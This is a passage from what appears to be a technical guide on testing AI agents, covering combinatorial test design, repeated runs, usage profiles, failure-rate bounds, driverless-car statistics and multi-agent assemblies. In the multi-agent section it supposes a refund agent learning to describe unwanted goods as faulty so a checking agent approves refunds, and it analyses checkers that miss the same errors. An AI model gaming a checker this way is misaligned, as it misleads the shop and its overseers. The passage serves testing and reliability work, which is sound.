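The covering array did better than chance but worse than a simple rule of thumb, and much worse than experience with other models. This was partly because of how the researchers defined the factors. They treated the kind and strength of the picture's distortion and the kind and strength of the question's distortion as four separate factors, so a failure that needed a particular value of each was a four-way interaction. If they had used two factors, one for the distorted picture and one for the distorted question, the same failure would have needed only two conditions, but covering all the pairs would have taken all 400 tests. The number of conditions behind a failure therefore depends partly on how the tester defines the factors.

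In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested language models with unsafe requests, and tested assistants that recommend places to drivers, including one made by BMW. For the assistants, they varied 13 features of a request, including cuisine, rating, slang and filler words. They compared tests built to cover four-way combinations of features with random tests and with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly recombines and alters the requests that came closest to causing a failure.

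On unsafe requests, the four-way tests found about as many failures as random tests. The search's failure rate was on average 2.2 times that of the best other method on unsafe requests, and 2.5 times on the driving assistants. But when the researchers grouped similar failures, the random and four-way tests found failures in more groups than the search did on four of the six models given unsafe requests.

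For the refund agent, a covering array seems the better start if the shop wants to report which conditions it has tried together. If it mainly wants to find as many failures as possible, it should devote more of its runs to past failures and to a search. It can reasonably do both because the pairwise array is small.

### Repeating each test

A test that passes once may fail the next time. If a combination makes the agent fail with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent runs is

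1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a combination fails in 30 per cent of runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 94 per cent with eight runs and 96 per cent with nine. Reaching 95 per cent therefore requires nine runs of each of the 16 tests, or 144 runs in total. At a minute each, they take under two and a half hours, compared with 24 days for ten runs of every combination.

Rarer failures need far more repeats:

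| Failure rate of the combination | Runs per test for a 95% chance | Runs for 16 tests | Runs for 48 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 144 | 432 |
| 10% | 29 | 464 | 1,392 |
| 1% | 299 | 4,784 | 14,352 |

The 95 per cent applies to each combination separately. If three unrelated combinations each fail in 30 per cent of runs, nine repeats have only an 88 per cent chance of exposing all three.

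The number of repeats should depend on how much the system varies. Wan and Wang's models always chose the most likely next token. When the two researchers reran tests on the two Qwen models, about 90 per cent of the tests that had failed did so again, and fewer than 1 per cent of the comparable tests that had passed now failed. A few repeats would be enough for those models. An agent that chooses its own searches is likely to vary more and so need more repeats.

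The testers could use the 144 runs for nine different pairwise arrays, running each once, rather than nine copies of the same array. Every pair would still appear in at least nine runs, but with different levels of the other factors, so the runs would cover many more triples. For example, at least one of the nine arrays would probably combine the new harness and the missing reply with an order that is due a refund. But with a single run of each test, the testers could not tell a combination that always fails from one that fails occasionally.

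Some failures will not be caused by any combination of conditions. If the agent fails in 2 per cent of runs whatever the conditions, 144 runs will contain about three such failures. The testers should repeat a failing test before they conclude that its conditions caused the failure.

### Coverage of data, outputs and situations

In the refund example, the testers choose the conditions and then create them. Much of machine learning instead uses data that already exist. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, by Lanus and Freeman, shows how to measure the coverage of such data. Its toy dataset describes an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl by whether each has hair, whether it bears live young and whether it lives in the ocean or the woods. The dataset contains 10 of the 12 possible pairs of values. One of the missing pairs is hair without live birth,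 so a model trained on these data would have no example of an animal like the platypus.

Counting pairs in this way treats one example and a thousand examples alike. In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, a pilot study of how often combinations appear in the data, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that a skewed dataset could make performance better or worse, and that adding more data did not always remove the effect. Covering arrays also ignore frequency, which is a serious drawback for estimating a failure rate.

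*Set-difference coverage* compares two datasets. Cody and colleagues define it as

SDCCᵗ(D_T, D_S) = |D_Tᵗ \ D_Sᵗ| ÷ |D_Tᵗ|

If D_S is the training data and D_T is the data in use, the set difference is the share of combinations in use that never appeared in training. The shop can also apply the formula to its tests. If last month's real requests contained 200 of the 229 pairs and an old set of tests lacked 50 of those 200, the set difference would be 25 per cent, and the 50 missing pairs would be the obvious tests to add.

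Cody and colleagues tried the measure on handwritten digits. They trained a model on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones, describing each image by four factors, such as the digit and the density of the ink. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the model recognised 49 per cent of the images whose pairs of factor values had all appeared in training and 18 per cent of those with at least one new pair. At 90 degrees, however, it recognised only 21 per cent of the images with no new pairs. The relation between coverage and errors also disappeared when the researchers left out a factor that captured the general appearance of the image.

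Other researchers use tests of small combinations to predict the results of larger ones. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) first assume that distortions act independently. If a model is right on 90 per cent of images under one distortion, 80 per cent under another and 70 per cent under a third, it should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent, under all three. They test this assumption by comparing its predictions for pairs of distortions with measured results. Where distortions interact, the researchers train a statistical model on the results for single distortions and pairs, then use it to predict the results for larger combinations.

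Across five classification tasks, the average error over large groups of combinations was below 7 per cent, and the method needed 60 to 80 per cent fewer model runs than testing every combination. Errors were larger where all three distortions were strong, and for the average of one such group the error was almost 11 percentage points. The approach suits distortions that grow steadily worse from one level to the next. Most of the refund agent's factors have no such order, and predictions from pairs cannot reveal a failure that appears only when three conditions occur together.

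Testers can also cover combinations of outputs. Rihani (2026), in *Reverse N-Wise Output-Oriented Testing for AI/ML and Quantum Computing Systems*, divided the outputs of a model that predicts people's income by properties such as its confidence and whether it favoured men or women, then searched for inputs that would produce every pair of these. The resulting 189 tests found all eight planted faults, while 189 random tests found six. A pairwise array of inputs found three, but it had only 25 tests, so that comparison is weak evidence about which method is better. The search also takes many model runs, 100 to 200 for each target.

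For an agent, the outputs include its actions. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes several measures of coverage for agents. The simplest is the share of available tools that the tests have made the agent use. If an agent has ten tools and the tests trigger three, tool coverage is 0.30. A single trivial call counts as much as a hundred varied ones, so the measure is useful for little besides finding untested tools.

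*Situation coverage* comes from robotics. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, argue that tests based on a robot's code or written requirements can miss situations its designers never thought of, such as snow. They propose listing what a robot may encounter and covering combinations of the items on the list. Coverage can be measured at the *macro* level, by how the test is set up (for instance, whether the map has trees), or at the *micro* level, by what happens during the run (for instance, whether the robot ever follows another vehicle).

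The refund agent's testers also need the micro kind, because the agent may never read a document they put in the archive. They should recalculate the array's coverage from their logs. Alexander and colleagues warn that a set of easy tests can satisfy any such measure. They also want testers to have a theory that justifies counting two situations as equivalent.

### Finding the combination that caused a failure

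When a test in a covering array fails, any of its combinations may be responsible. Suppose that test 2 in the refund table fails and the other 15 pass, and that a single pair of levels caused the failure. Test 2 contains 28 pairs. Of these, 21 also occur in tests that passed, so the testers can rule them out. Seven remain:

- whole order and 15–30 days
- whole order and outdated policy
- 15–30 days and confirmed payment
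- 15–30 days and outdated policy
- 15–30 days and no note
- outdated policy and no note
- outdated policy and present harness

The obvious pair to suspect is the outdated policy with an order delivered 15 to 30 days ago. To check, the testers keep those two levels and change the other six: one item, a payment error, a correct note, Spanish, the new harness and a checking agent. If this seventeenth test also fails, that pair is the only explanation left, because the other six candidate pairs each include a level that has changed, and every new pair has already appeared in one of the 15 passing tests. If it passes, the testers can return to test 2 and change one factor at a time.

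This approach is adaptive, since the testers choose the last test after seeing the earlier results. If they must choose every test in advance, they can use a *locating array*, in which each possible faulty combination would produce a different pattern of failing tests. A *detecting array* also prevents testers from mistaking a faulty combination for a sound one, even if there are more faulty combinations than they assumed. For the shopping app without its constraints, Jin and colleagues give a 13-test covering array, a 19-test locating array for one faulty pair and a 24-test detecting array.

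Lanus and Freeman wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet applied combinatorial methods of this kind to locate faults in AI systems. Randomness is one obvious difficulty, because all these methods treat a passing test as proof that the combinations in it are harmless. A pair of conditions that causes failure in 30 per cent of runs has a 4 per cent chance of passing nine times in a row. Testers who relied on that result would rule out the pair that causes the failure and look for the cause among harmless pairs.

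The testers should therefore compare failure rates. They could run test 2 and the seventeenth test 50 times each, then repeat both with the current policy instead of the outdated one. If the failures largely disappear in both cases, the policy document is at least part of the cause. They could check the delivery date in a similar way, using a 10-day-old order. They should also read the trajectories of the failing runs, where they would find the agent retrieving the old document and applying its 14-day limit.

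## Estimating how often the system fails in use

The shop can learn from the pairwise tests that an outdated policy document causes wrong refusals, but not how many customers will receive one. A covering array includes each condition as often as it takes to cover the pairs. In 10 of the shop's 16 tests, for example, the payment service returns an error or no reply, though both should be very rare in real use. The share of tests that fail therefore depends on how the testers built the array as well as on the agent.

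### The usage profile

To turn test results into a failure rate, the testers need a *usage profile*, which gives the probability of each kind of request in real use. Software engineers often call it an operational profile. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, divide the requests a system may receive into K classes that don't overlap. The failure rate in use is then

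p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + p_Kθ_K

where p_k is the probability that a request belongs to class k, and θ_k is the failure rate within that class.

Suppose the shop uses two classes. A request is routine if the payment service is working, the policy search returns only the current document and the agent has no wrong note about the customer. All other requests are unusual. Routine requests make up 90 per cent of real use and fail 1 per cent of the time, while unusual ones make up 10 per cent and fail 20 per cent of the time. The failure rate in use is

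0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

The same agent, with the same failure rate in each class, gives very different results with other mixes of requests:

| Mix of requests | Routine | Unusual | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use today | 90% | 10% | 2.9% |
| Evenly split tests | 50% | 50% | 10.5% |
| Pairwise array | 12.5% | 87.5% | 17.6% |
| Real use if unusual requests become more common | 70% | 30% | 6.7% |

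The pairwise array scores worst because only tests 1 and 15 are routine by this definition.

Unusual requests are a tenth of real use but cause about two-thirds of the failures, so the shop has to know their share of use fairly accurately. If 20 of 200 logged requests were unusual, the true share could easily be anywhere from 7 to 15 per cent. The overall failure rate could then be anywhere from about 2.3 to 3.8 per cent, even if the testers knew the exact rate within each class.

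A new system has even fewer logs, so the estimate also depends on what the testers assumed beforehand. Tunctürk and colleagues express this dependence as a range. If m of M logged requests belong to a class, its estimated share runs from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight of the prior assumption, counted in requests. With s = 2 and 2 unusual requests out of 20, the range is 9 to 18 per cent. With 20 out of 200, it narrows to between 9.9 and 10.9 per cent. Sampling error adds further uncertainty.

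The classes must also be recognisable in a log. Tunctürk and colleagues tested models that read a chemical's hazard statements from an official web page, and they sorted the chemicals by whether the official record listed one statement or several. They acknowledge that nobody could sort incoming requests this way, because the number of statements is part of the answer. The shop has a similar problem because no log marks a note as wrong, so someone has to check a sample by hand.

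### Adding probabilities to the operating domain

An operating domain normally lists the conditions a system should handle, but not how common they are. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, published in September 2026, proposes adding these probabilities and drawing tests at random from the resulting distribution. Its main example is an automatic train that has to detect obstacles.

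The modeller starts with something like a factor table, listing the objects that may appear, their properties and the levels of each property. She then estimates how common each level is on its own, using public statistics where they exist. She also describes in simple terms how the properties depend on one another, for example that high-speed lines have gentler curves than regional ones. Software uses these descriptions to calculate the probability of every combination, so she needn't fill in an enormous table by hand.

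The dependencies matter for the refund agent too. Suppose 5 per cent of searches return the outdated policy and 5 per cent of customers have a wrong note. If the two were independent, they would occur together in 0.25 per cent of requests. But in the headphones case the outdated policy led to the wrong note, and a customer who writes again may be affected by both, so the true figure could be close to 5 per cent.

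A simpler example in the proposal shows why the probabilities are necessary. A program recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs, and its developer promises 90 per cent accuracy in Germany. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, and measures 94 per cent. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs, and measures 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the program's accuracy there is 90.7 per cent. Both testers ran their tests correctly, but they would disagree about whether the developer kept the promise.

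This is the reason for the proposal's objection to combinatorial testing. A tester who covers combinations of animal, colour and snout length will pick roughly equal numbers of long-snouted and short-snouted cats, regardless of how common each is in Germany. According to the proposal, the results are not statistically valid because they are unrelated to the place where people will use the program.

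This is right if the tester reports the share of passed tests as an accuracy figure. But a covering array is meant to find failures, and random sampling often misses rare combinations. If a pair of conditions occurs once in 10,000 requests, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10 per cent chance of including it, while the pairwise array is certain to include it.

The two methods can also be combined, and the proposal itself explains how. The tester assigns each existing test to a class and multiplies its result by the class's share of real use divided by its share of the tests. In the evenly split tests, each routine result gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each unusual one a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted failure rate is

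0.5 × 1.8 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 20% = 2.9%,

which is the rate in use.

Reweighting only works if the tests include all but the rarest classes, since no weight can make up for missing results. The failure rate should also be about the same throughout each class. The pairwise array would give a poor estimate because its two routine tests would carry 90 per cent of the weight, and one of them is a question about an order over 30 days old. The shop should keep the array for finding failures and add a random sample of ordinary requests for estimating the rate.

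Even a correct average can hide a group for whom the system works badly. In another of the proposal's examples, a train is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. Suppose it misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average almost exactly meets the requirement, although the train misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. The proposal's solution is to test the requirement separately for each group. The shop should likewise report a separate failure rate for requests in Spanish.

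### How many runs an estimate needs

Suppose the shop wants to show that its agent fails in fewer than 5 per cent of real requests. The true rate is 2.9 per cent, but chance could make a good agent look bad or a bad one look good. The proposal uses a standard formula for the number of runs that keeps both risks small:

n ≥ (z_α√(p(1 − p)) + z_β√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² ÷ (p₀ − p)²

Here p₀ is the limit, p is the rate the testers expect, and z_α and z_β depend on the risks of error they accept. For a 5 per cent risk of each error, both are 1.645. With p₀ = 0.05 and p = 0.029, the formula gives about 910 runs, which take about 15 hours at a minute each.

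Mistakes that cost money need a lower limit. Suppose the shop wants fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests to end in a payment to the wrong person, and it has never seen this happen in a test. As in the earlier calculation for repeated tests, the chance of n independent runs without such a payment is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is its true probability. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p, the testers need enough clean runs that a system failing at rate p would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing them. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

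p ≈ 3/n.

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the testers need about 47,000 runs in total.

An agent that only just meets the requirement will rarely complete the test without a failure. One that sends money to the wrong person once in 20,000 requests fails half as often as the shop allows, but has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 runs without making that mistake. An agent that fails a tenth as often as the shop allows has a 74 per cent chance.

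### Repeated requests and changing conditions

The 3/n rule assumes that each run is a new, independent draw from the usage profile. Testers often break this assumption by repeating a small number of requests. Tunctürk and colleagues gave each of nine chemicals to three models ten times. One of the models, GPT-5-mini, made no mistakes in 90 runs, and the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below 3.3 per cent. But if the ten runs on each chemical always agree, there are really only nine observations, and the bound is 28 per cent. (With so few observations, the testers have to solve the full equation, because 3/n is too rough.)

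The researchers point out this problem. They kept 267 runs across all three models and put the effective number of observations between 9 and 267. When they counted chemicals instead of runs, the top of their estimated range for GPT-5-mini's failure probability rose from 3.6 to 33.5 per cent.

A common approximation for the effective number of observations is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per request and ρ measures how strongly runs on the same request agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). If the shop reaches 30,000 runs by repeating 3,000 requests ten times, and ρ is 0.5, it has the equivalent of only about 5,500 independent runs. A clean record then shows a rate below roughly 1 in 1,800 instead of 1 in 10,000. Repeats help testers diagnose a particular combination, as described earlier, but for estimating a rate it is better to spend the runs on new requests.

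The bound also applies only to the mix of requests in the tests. Littlewood and Strigini stress in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a reliability figure describes a product in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to convert a figure from one environment to another.

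Reweighting helps with this when only the mix of known classes changes. Suppose the shop has shown that payments go to the wrong person in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests when 10 per cent of requests are unusual. In the worst case, all these mistakes occur in unusual requests. If the unusual share grows to 30 per cent, the bound rises to 3 in 10,000, so the shop needs to watch for such shifts after release. The test results give no bound for a condition that never occurred in the tests, such as a renamed field in the payment service.

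### Failures too rare to demonstrate by testing

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a refund agent. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. The wait would be about 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. One failure would also be too few to estimate the rate precisely.

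Butler and Finelli tested whether engineers could avoid the wait by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

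Fixing bugs improves reliability more and more slowly, because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to be found first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

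Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what to expect from a system that has never failed. For an observer with no earlier opinion about its reliability, the probability that a system with t₀ hours of perfect operation will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one, but only a 10 per cent chance of running for another 9,000. For an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, testers would need to have already observed a billion.

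If an observer starts with a more favourable opinion, based on the system's design or its developers' record, the test results add very little to it. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but tests it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe this before the test begins. A good record gives little support for that belief. If a development method has succeeded in all ten previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is only 11/12.

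These arguments are strongest for software that handles many inputs a second. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, reaching their target takes 1.14 million years of testing for a system with ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for a system with one input a day. The slower system needs fewer tests because it receives so few inputs during a ten-hour mission.

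The refund agent benefits in a similar way because its requests are separate, so the testers can run many at once. 30,000 one-minute runs take 21 days on one computer, or less than a day on 25, which makes a limit of 1 in 10,000 practical to test. Testing a limit of one in a billion would take three billion runs, or about 5,700 years on one computer.

### Driverless cars

Cars lie between these two cases. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rates are no higher.

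| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

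The figure of 275 million miles comes from the same formula as the 3/n rule. A hundred cars driven day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show before release that the cars cause fewer deaths or injuries than human drivers. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

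Driverless taxis have since covered far greater distances in service. In September 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reported on more than 270 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas up to the end of June. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than its benchmark for human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or worse.

This is strong evidence for injuries, because the difference is much larger than the 20 per cent in the table and the distance is also greater. It is much weaker evidence for deaths. The total is close to the 275 million miles, but that figure assumes a record with no deaths and refers to the average for all American roads. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even a large improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance.

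The miles also come from a particular usage profile. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) noted that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Results differ even between cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a crash rate 68 per cent lower overall, but 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. If Waymo moved most of its cars from Phoenix to San Francisco, its average advantage would probably shrink even if the cars stayed the same.

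Kalra and Paddock's argument about release still holds, because most of this evidence could come only from cars already in use. Waymo treats the crash data as a retrospective check and uses other methods to decide whether its system is ready for the road.

### Testing rare conditions more often

Testers can save many runs by creating dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real use, then correcting the estimate for the difference. This method, called *importance sampling*, uses the same weights as before, except that the testers choose the mix of tests deliberately. For example, they could use it to estimate how often the new harness pays a customer twice because the payment service did not reply.

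1. They estimate how often the condition occurs in real use. Here, one refund in 1,000 gets no reply.
2. They choose a higher probability for the tests and withhold the reply in half of the runs.
3. They run the tests and count the failures. If the harness pays twice in a fifth of the runs without a reply, about 10 per cent of all runs fail.
4. They weight each failure by the condition's probability in real use divided by its probability in the tests, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002.
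5. They add up the weighted failures and divide by the total number of runs. The result is 10% × 0.002 = 0.02%, or 2 double payments in 10,000 refunds.

The testers need about 225 runs to get an estimate whose standard error is a fifth of its value. If they drew refunds at random from real use, they would need about 125,000 runs, roughly 550 times as many.

The saving is this large only because all the double payments in the example occur when there is no reply. Suppose one of the 225 runs ended in a double payment even though the service replied. Replies are twice as common in real use as in these tests, so this failure would have a weight of about 2, a thousand times that of the others, and would alone raise the estimate from 0.02 to about 0.9 per cent. Even if no such failure appears, only about 112 runs include a reply, so by the 3/n rule the failure rate in ordinary refunds could still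 be as high as 2.7 per cent. The shop should therefore present the result as the rate of double payments caused by missing replies and test ordinary refunds separately.

The estimate also depends on the figure in step 1 being right. If the real service fails to reply to one refund in 500, double payments are twice as common as the testers calculated, and doing more runs won't correct the error. The simulated service has to fail in the same way as the real one, too.

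A search program like the ones engineers use to test driving systems can help testers decide which conditions to favour. But they can't estimate the failure rate by counting the failures the program finds, because it keeps moving towards conditions that have already caused failures. Once the search has shown where the failures lie, the testers should set a fixed probability of choosing each condition and draw a new set of tests for the estimate.

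## Testing connected AI systems together

In the shop's factor table, the second checking agent is either absent or present. When present, it reads each decision the refund agent proposes and approves or rejects it before the shop acts. The two agents form an *assembly*, a group of AI agents connected so that one agent's output becomes another's input. The shop could test each agent alone, find that both work well, and still not know how often the pair gets a refund wrong.

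Engineers usually test the parts of a system first and then concentrate on the connections, so that they don't have to repeat all the earlier work. This approach assumes that a part will work the same way once it is connected. Richard and colleagues identify a second condition, which is that engineers must be able to work out how the whole behaves from the parts and their connections. In ordinary software, programmers specify each connection in advance, so testers can check both sides against the specification. Between two agents, the connection is text that one agent writes during the run and the other interprets.

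Suppose a tester tests the checking agent on proposals she has typed herself, such as "refund $80, whole order, delivered 20 days ago". Once the two agents are connected, the checking agent gets whatever the refund agent writes, which might be three polite paragraphs that argue for a refusal and leave out the delivery date. Her results may not hold for messages like that. The tests of the Rasa chatbot software had the same weakness, because developers had entered the customers' intentions by hand.

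### What can go wrong between agents

Richard and colleagues describe four pathways that make assemblies hard to test: emergence, joint inconsistency, propagation and configuration.

*Emergence* means that the assembly does something testers can't trace to any single agent. For example, the refund agent might save a note that the checking agent rejected a late refund for "unwanted" headphones and approved one for "faulty" headphones. After a few weeks of such notes, it may start describing unwanted goods as faulty. Testing the refund agent alone would not produce these notes, and the checking agent would have applied its rules correctly throughout.

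In a *joint inconsistency*, outputs that are each valid on their own contradict each other. If a customer asks for a refund or a replacement, a refund agent may pay her $80 while a stock agent sends her new headphones. In Richard and colleagues' military example, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and surveillance. Each plan is sound, but the plans are based on different positions for the same forces. The fault exists only once someone combines the plans, so no test of a single planner can find it.

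*Propagation* means that an error passes along a chain of agents and seems more credible each time one repeats it. The refund agent reads the old policy document and writes "the refund period is 14 days". The checking agent accepts this as fact. A third agent, which writes the shop's monthly report, then cites a limit that two agents appear to have confirmed. According to Richard and colleagues, whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself.

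*Configuration* is the choice of which agents exchange messages, who sees the original records and which model does which job. Richard and colleagues argue that these choices affect results as much as the agents themselves do, though the evidence is mixed.

### When two checks miss the same errors

People add a second check to catch what the first one misses. Suppose two checks each miss 5 per cent of wrong decisions. If their misses are independent, both checks miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of wrong decisions, or 1 in 400. If they always miss the same decisions, both miss 5 per cent, and the second check adds nothing. Testing each check separately can't distinguish these two cases, because each check's miss rate is 5 per cent in both.

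To find out, the testers have to give both checks the same wrong decisions and count how many get past both. With 400 wrong decisions, each check should miss about 20. About one will get past both if the misses are independent, and about 20 if they coincide. In general, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each check and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 2.6 per cent, about ten times the figure for independent checks.

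More checks don't solve the problem if the agents make the same errors. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes a design that gets its reliability from redundancy and consensus instead of from better individual agents. If five agents vote and each is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong in about 0.12 per cent of cases when their errors are independent, but in 5 per cent when all five make the same errors.

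Richard and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model can fail together for the same reason, and suggest buying from different suppliers. That would help less in the headphones case, because if both agents search the same archive, both can find the old 14-day document, whichever models they use. It would be better for the checking agent to get the refund period from another source, such as a setting that the shop's managers maintain.

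The refund agent fails in 2.9 per cent of real requests. Routine requests account for 0.9 percentage points of this, and unusual ones, such as those with an outdated document or a wrong note, for the other 2. If the checking agent missed 5 per cent of all these failures, 0.145 per cent of requests would still go wrong. But suppose it misses 5 per cent of the routine failures and half of the unusual ones, because it reads the same documents and notes. Then the rate is

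0.9% × 0.05 + 2% × 0.5 = 1.045%,

which is about seven times as high. The testers therefore have to measure the checking agent on mistakes that the refund agent really makes.

Testers also need to test the checking agent on correct decisions. The refund agent decides 97.1 per cent of requests correctly. If the checking agent overrules 3 per cent of those decisions, it creates new failures in 2.9 per cent of requests, as many as the refund agent caused alone.

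### How multi-agent systems fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied records of 1,642 runs from seven *frameworks*, ready-made software for building and connecting agents. With expert annotators, they analysed 150 records and identified 14 kinds of failure. The annotators largely agreed on the labels, with a κ of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers then used a language model to label failures in the larger collection.

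| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Ambiguous instructions, unclear roles |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Breakdowns in communication, conflicting objectives |
| Checking of the work | 23.5% | Missing or inadequate checks |

About a third of the failures arose between agents, where tests of single agents are least likely to find them. The table shows each type's share of the failures, not how often systems fail. The models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the shares may be different today. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a developer can't work out from a system's design which of the 14 failures to expect.

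The causes of a failure can be hard to establish. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs often finish without any error message, and that language models used to judge the same results can give different explanations of what went wrong. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one run because causes can interact. It examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it leaves out cases where agents misunderstood each other but still reached the right answer.

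### Comparing frameworks with models

*MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent designs in three frameworks, each with three mid-priced models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), across six domains, including travel booking and resistance to attacks by another agent. The best and worst scores differed by an average of 14.2 points when only the model changed and 12.4 points when only the framework changed. On the travel tasks, Haiku scored 90.4 in the smolagents framework and 59.5 in LlamaIndex.

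They also found a failure that occurred when GPT-5-mini ran in the smolagents framework, but not when it ran in the other frameworks or when other models ran in smolagents. Smolagents requires the model to call a tool at every step, and GPT-5-mini responded by repeatedly asking the simulated user to clarify the request. After using up the five questions allowed, it misread the error message and tried the same call up to 23 times.

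Chance accounts for part of both averages, since the best and worst of three noisy scores will differ even if there is no real difference in performance. The researchers also chose models of similar ability, which limits how much the choice of model could matter. *MDGYM* (2026) compared eight models of widely varying ability in three frameworks, on 50 problems in molecular simulation. The choice of model mattered far more there, and each proprietary model's score varied by at most three problems between frameworks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that the gap between frameworks for coding agents shrank over three successive generations of Claude, from 19.4 points to 3.8 and then 0.9.

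This trend may not continue. In the comparison of harnesses described earlier, a later model, Claude Opus 5, solved almost twice as many tasks in one harness as in another. Comparisons of coding agents are also weak evidence about assemblies, because they mostly measure the software around a single agent.

In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) compared ways of connecting 4 to 100 agents. They kept the model the same and changed only which agents could exchange messages. No single network was best for every task. When all the agents had to agree on one answer, only the network in which every agent could message every other succeeded consistently. When 50 agents had to pair off, however, that network had a success rate of 24 per cent, against 80 per cent for a hierarchy. The rules may explain some of this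 gap, because agents in the hierarchy had 13 rounds of messages and those in the fully connected network had three.

Which model does which job also matters. *OptAgent* (2026) tested a system for operating buildings in which an orchestrator agent plans the work and specialist agents carry it out. The researchers tried five model sizes in each role, 25 pairings in all, and accuracy depended mainly on the orchestrator. If the shop has one strong model and one cheap one, it should try each as the refund agent and as the checking agent.

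### Gains smaller than the noise

If the shop adds a checking agent and the failure rate falls, the improvement may be due to chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) measured how far results can differ when coordination has no effect. The researchers gave customer-service agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 a shared store of notes about failed attempts. One set-up ignored the notes, another gave the agent a summary of them, and a third inserted a warning whenever the agent repeated a failed call. On the first attempt at each of 100 tasks, the store was empty, so all three set-ups should have performed alike.

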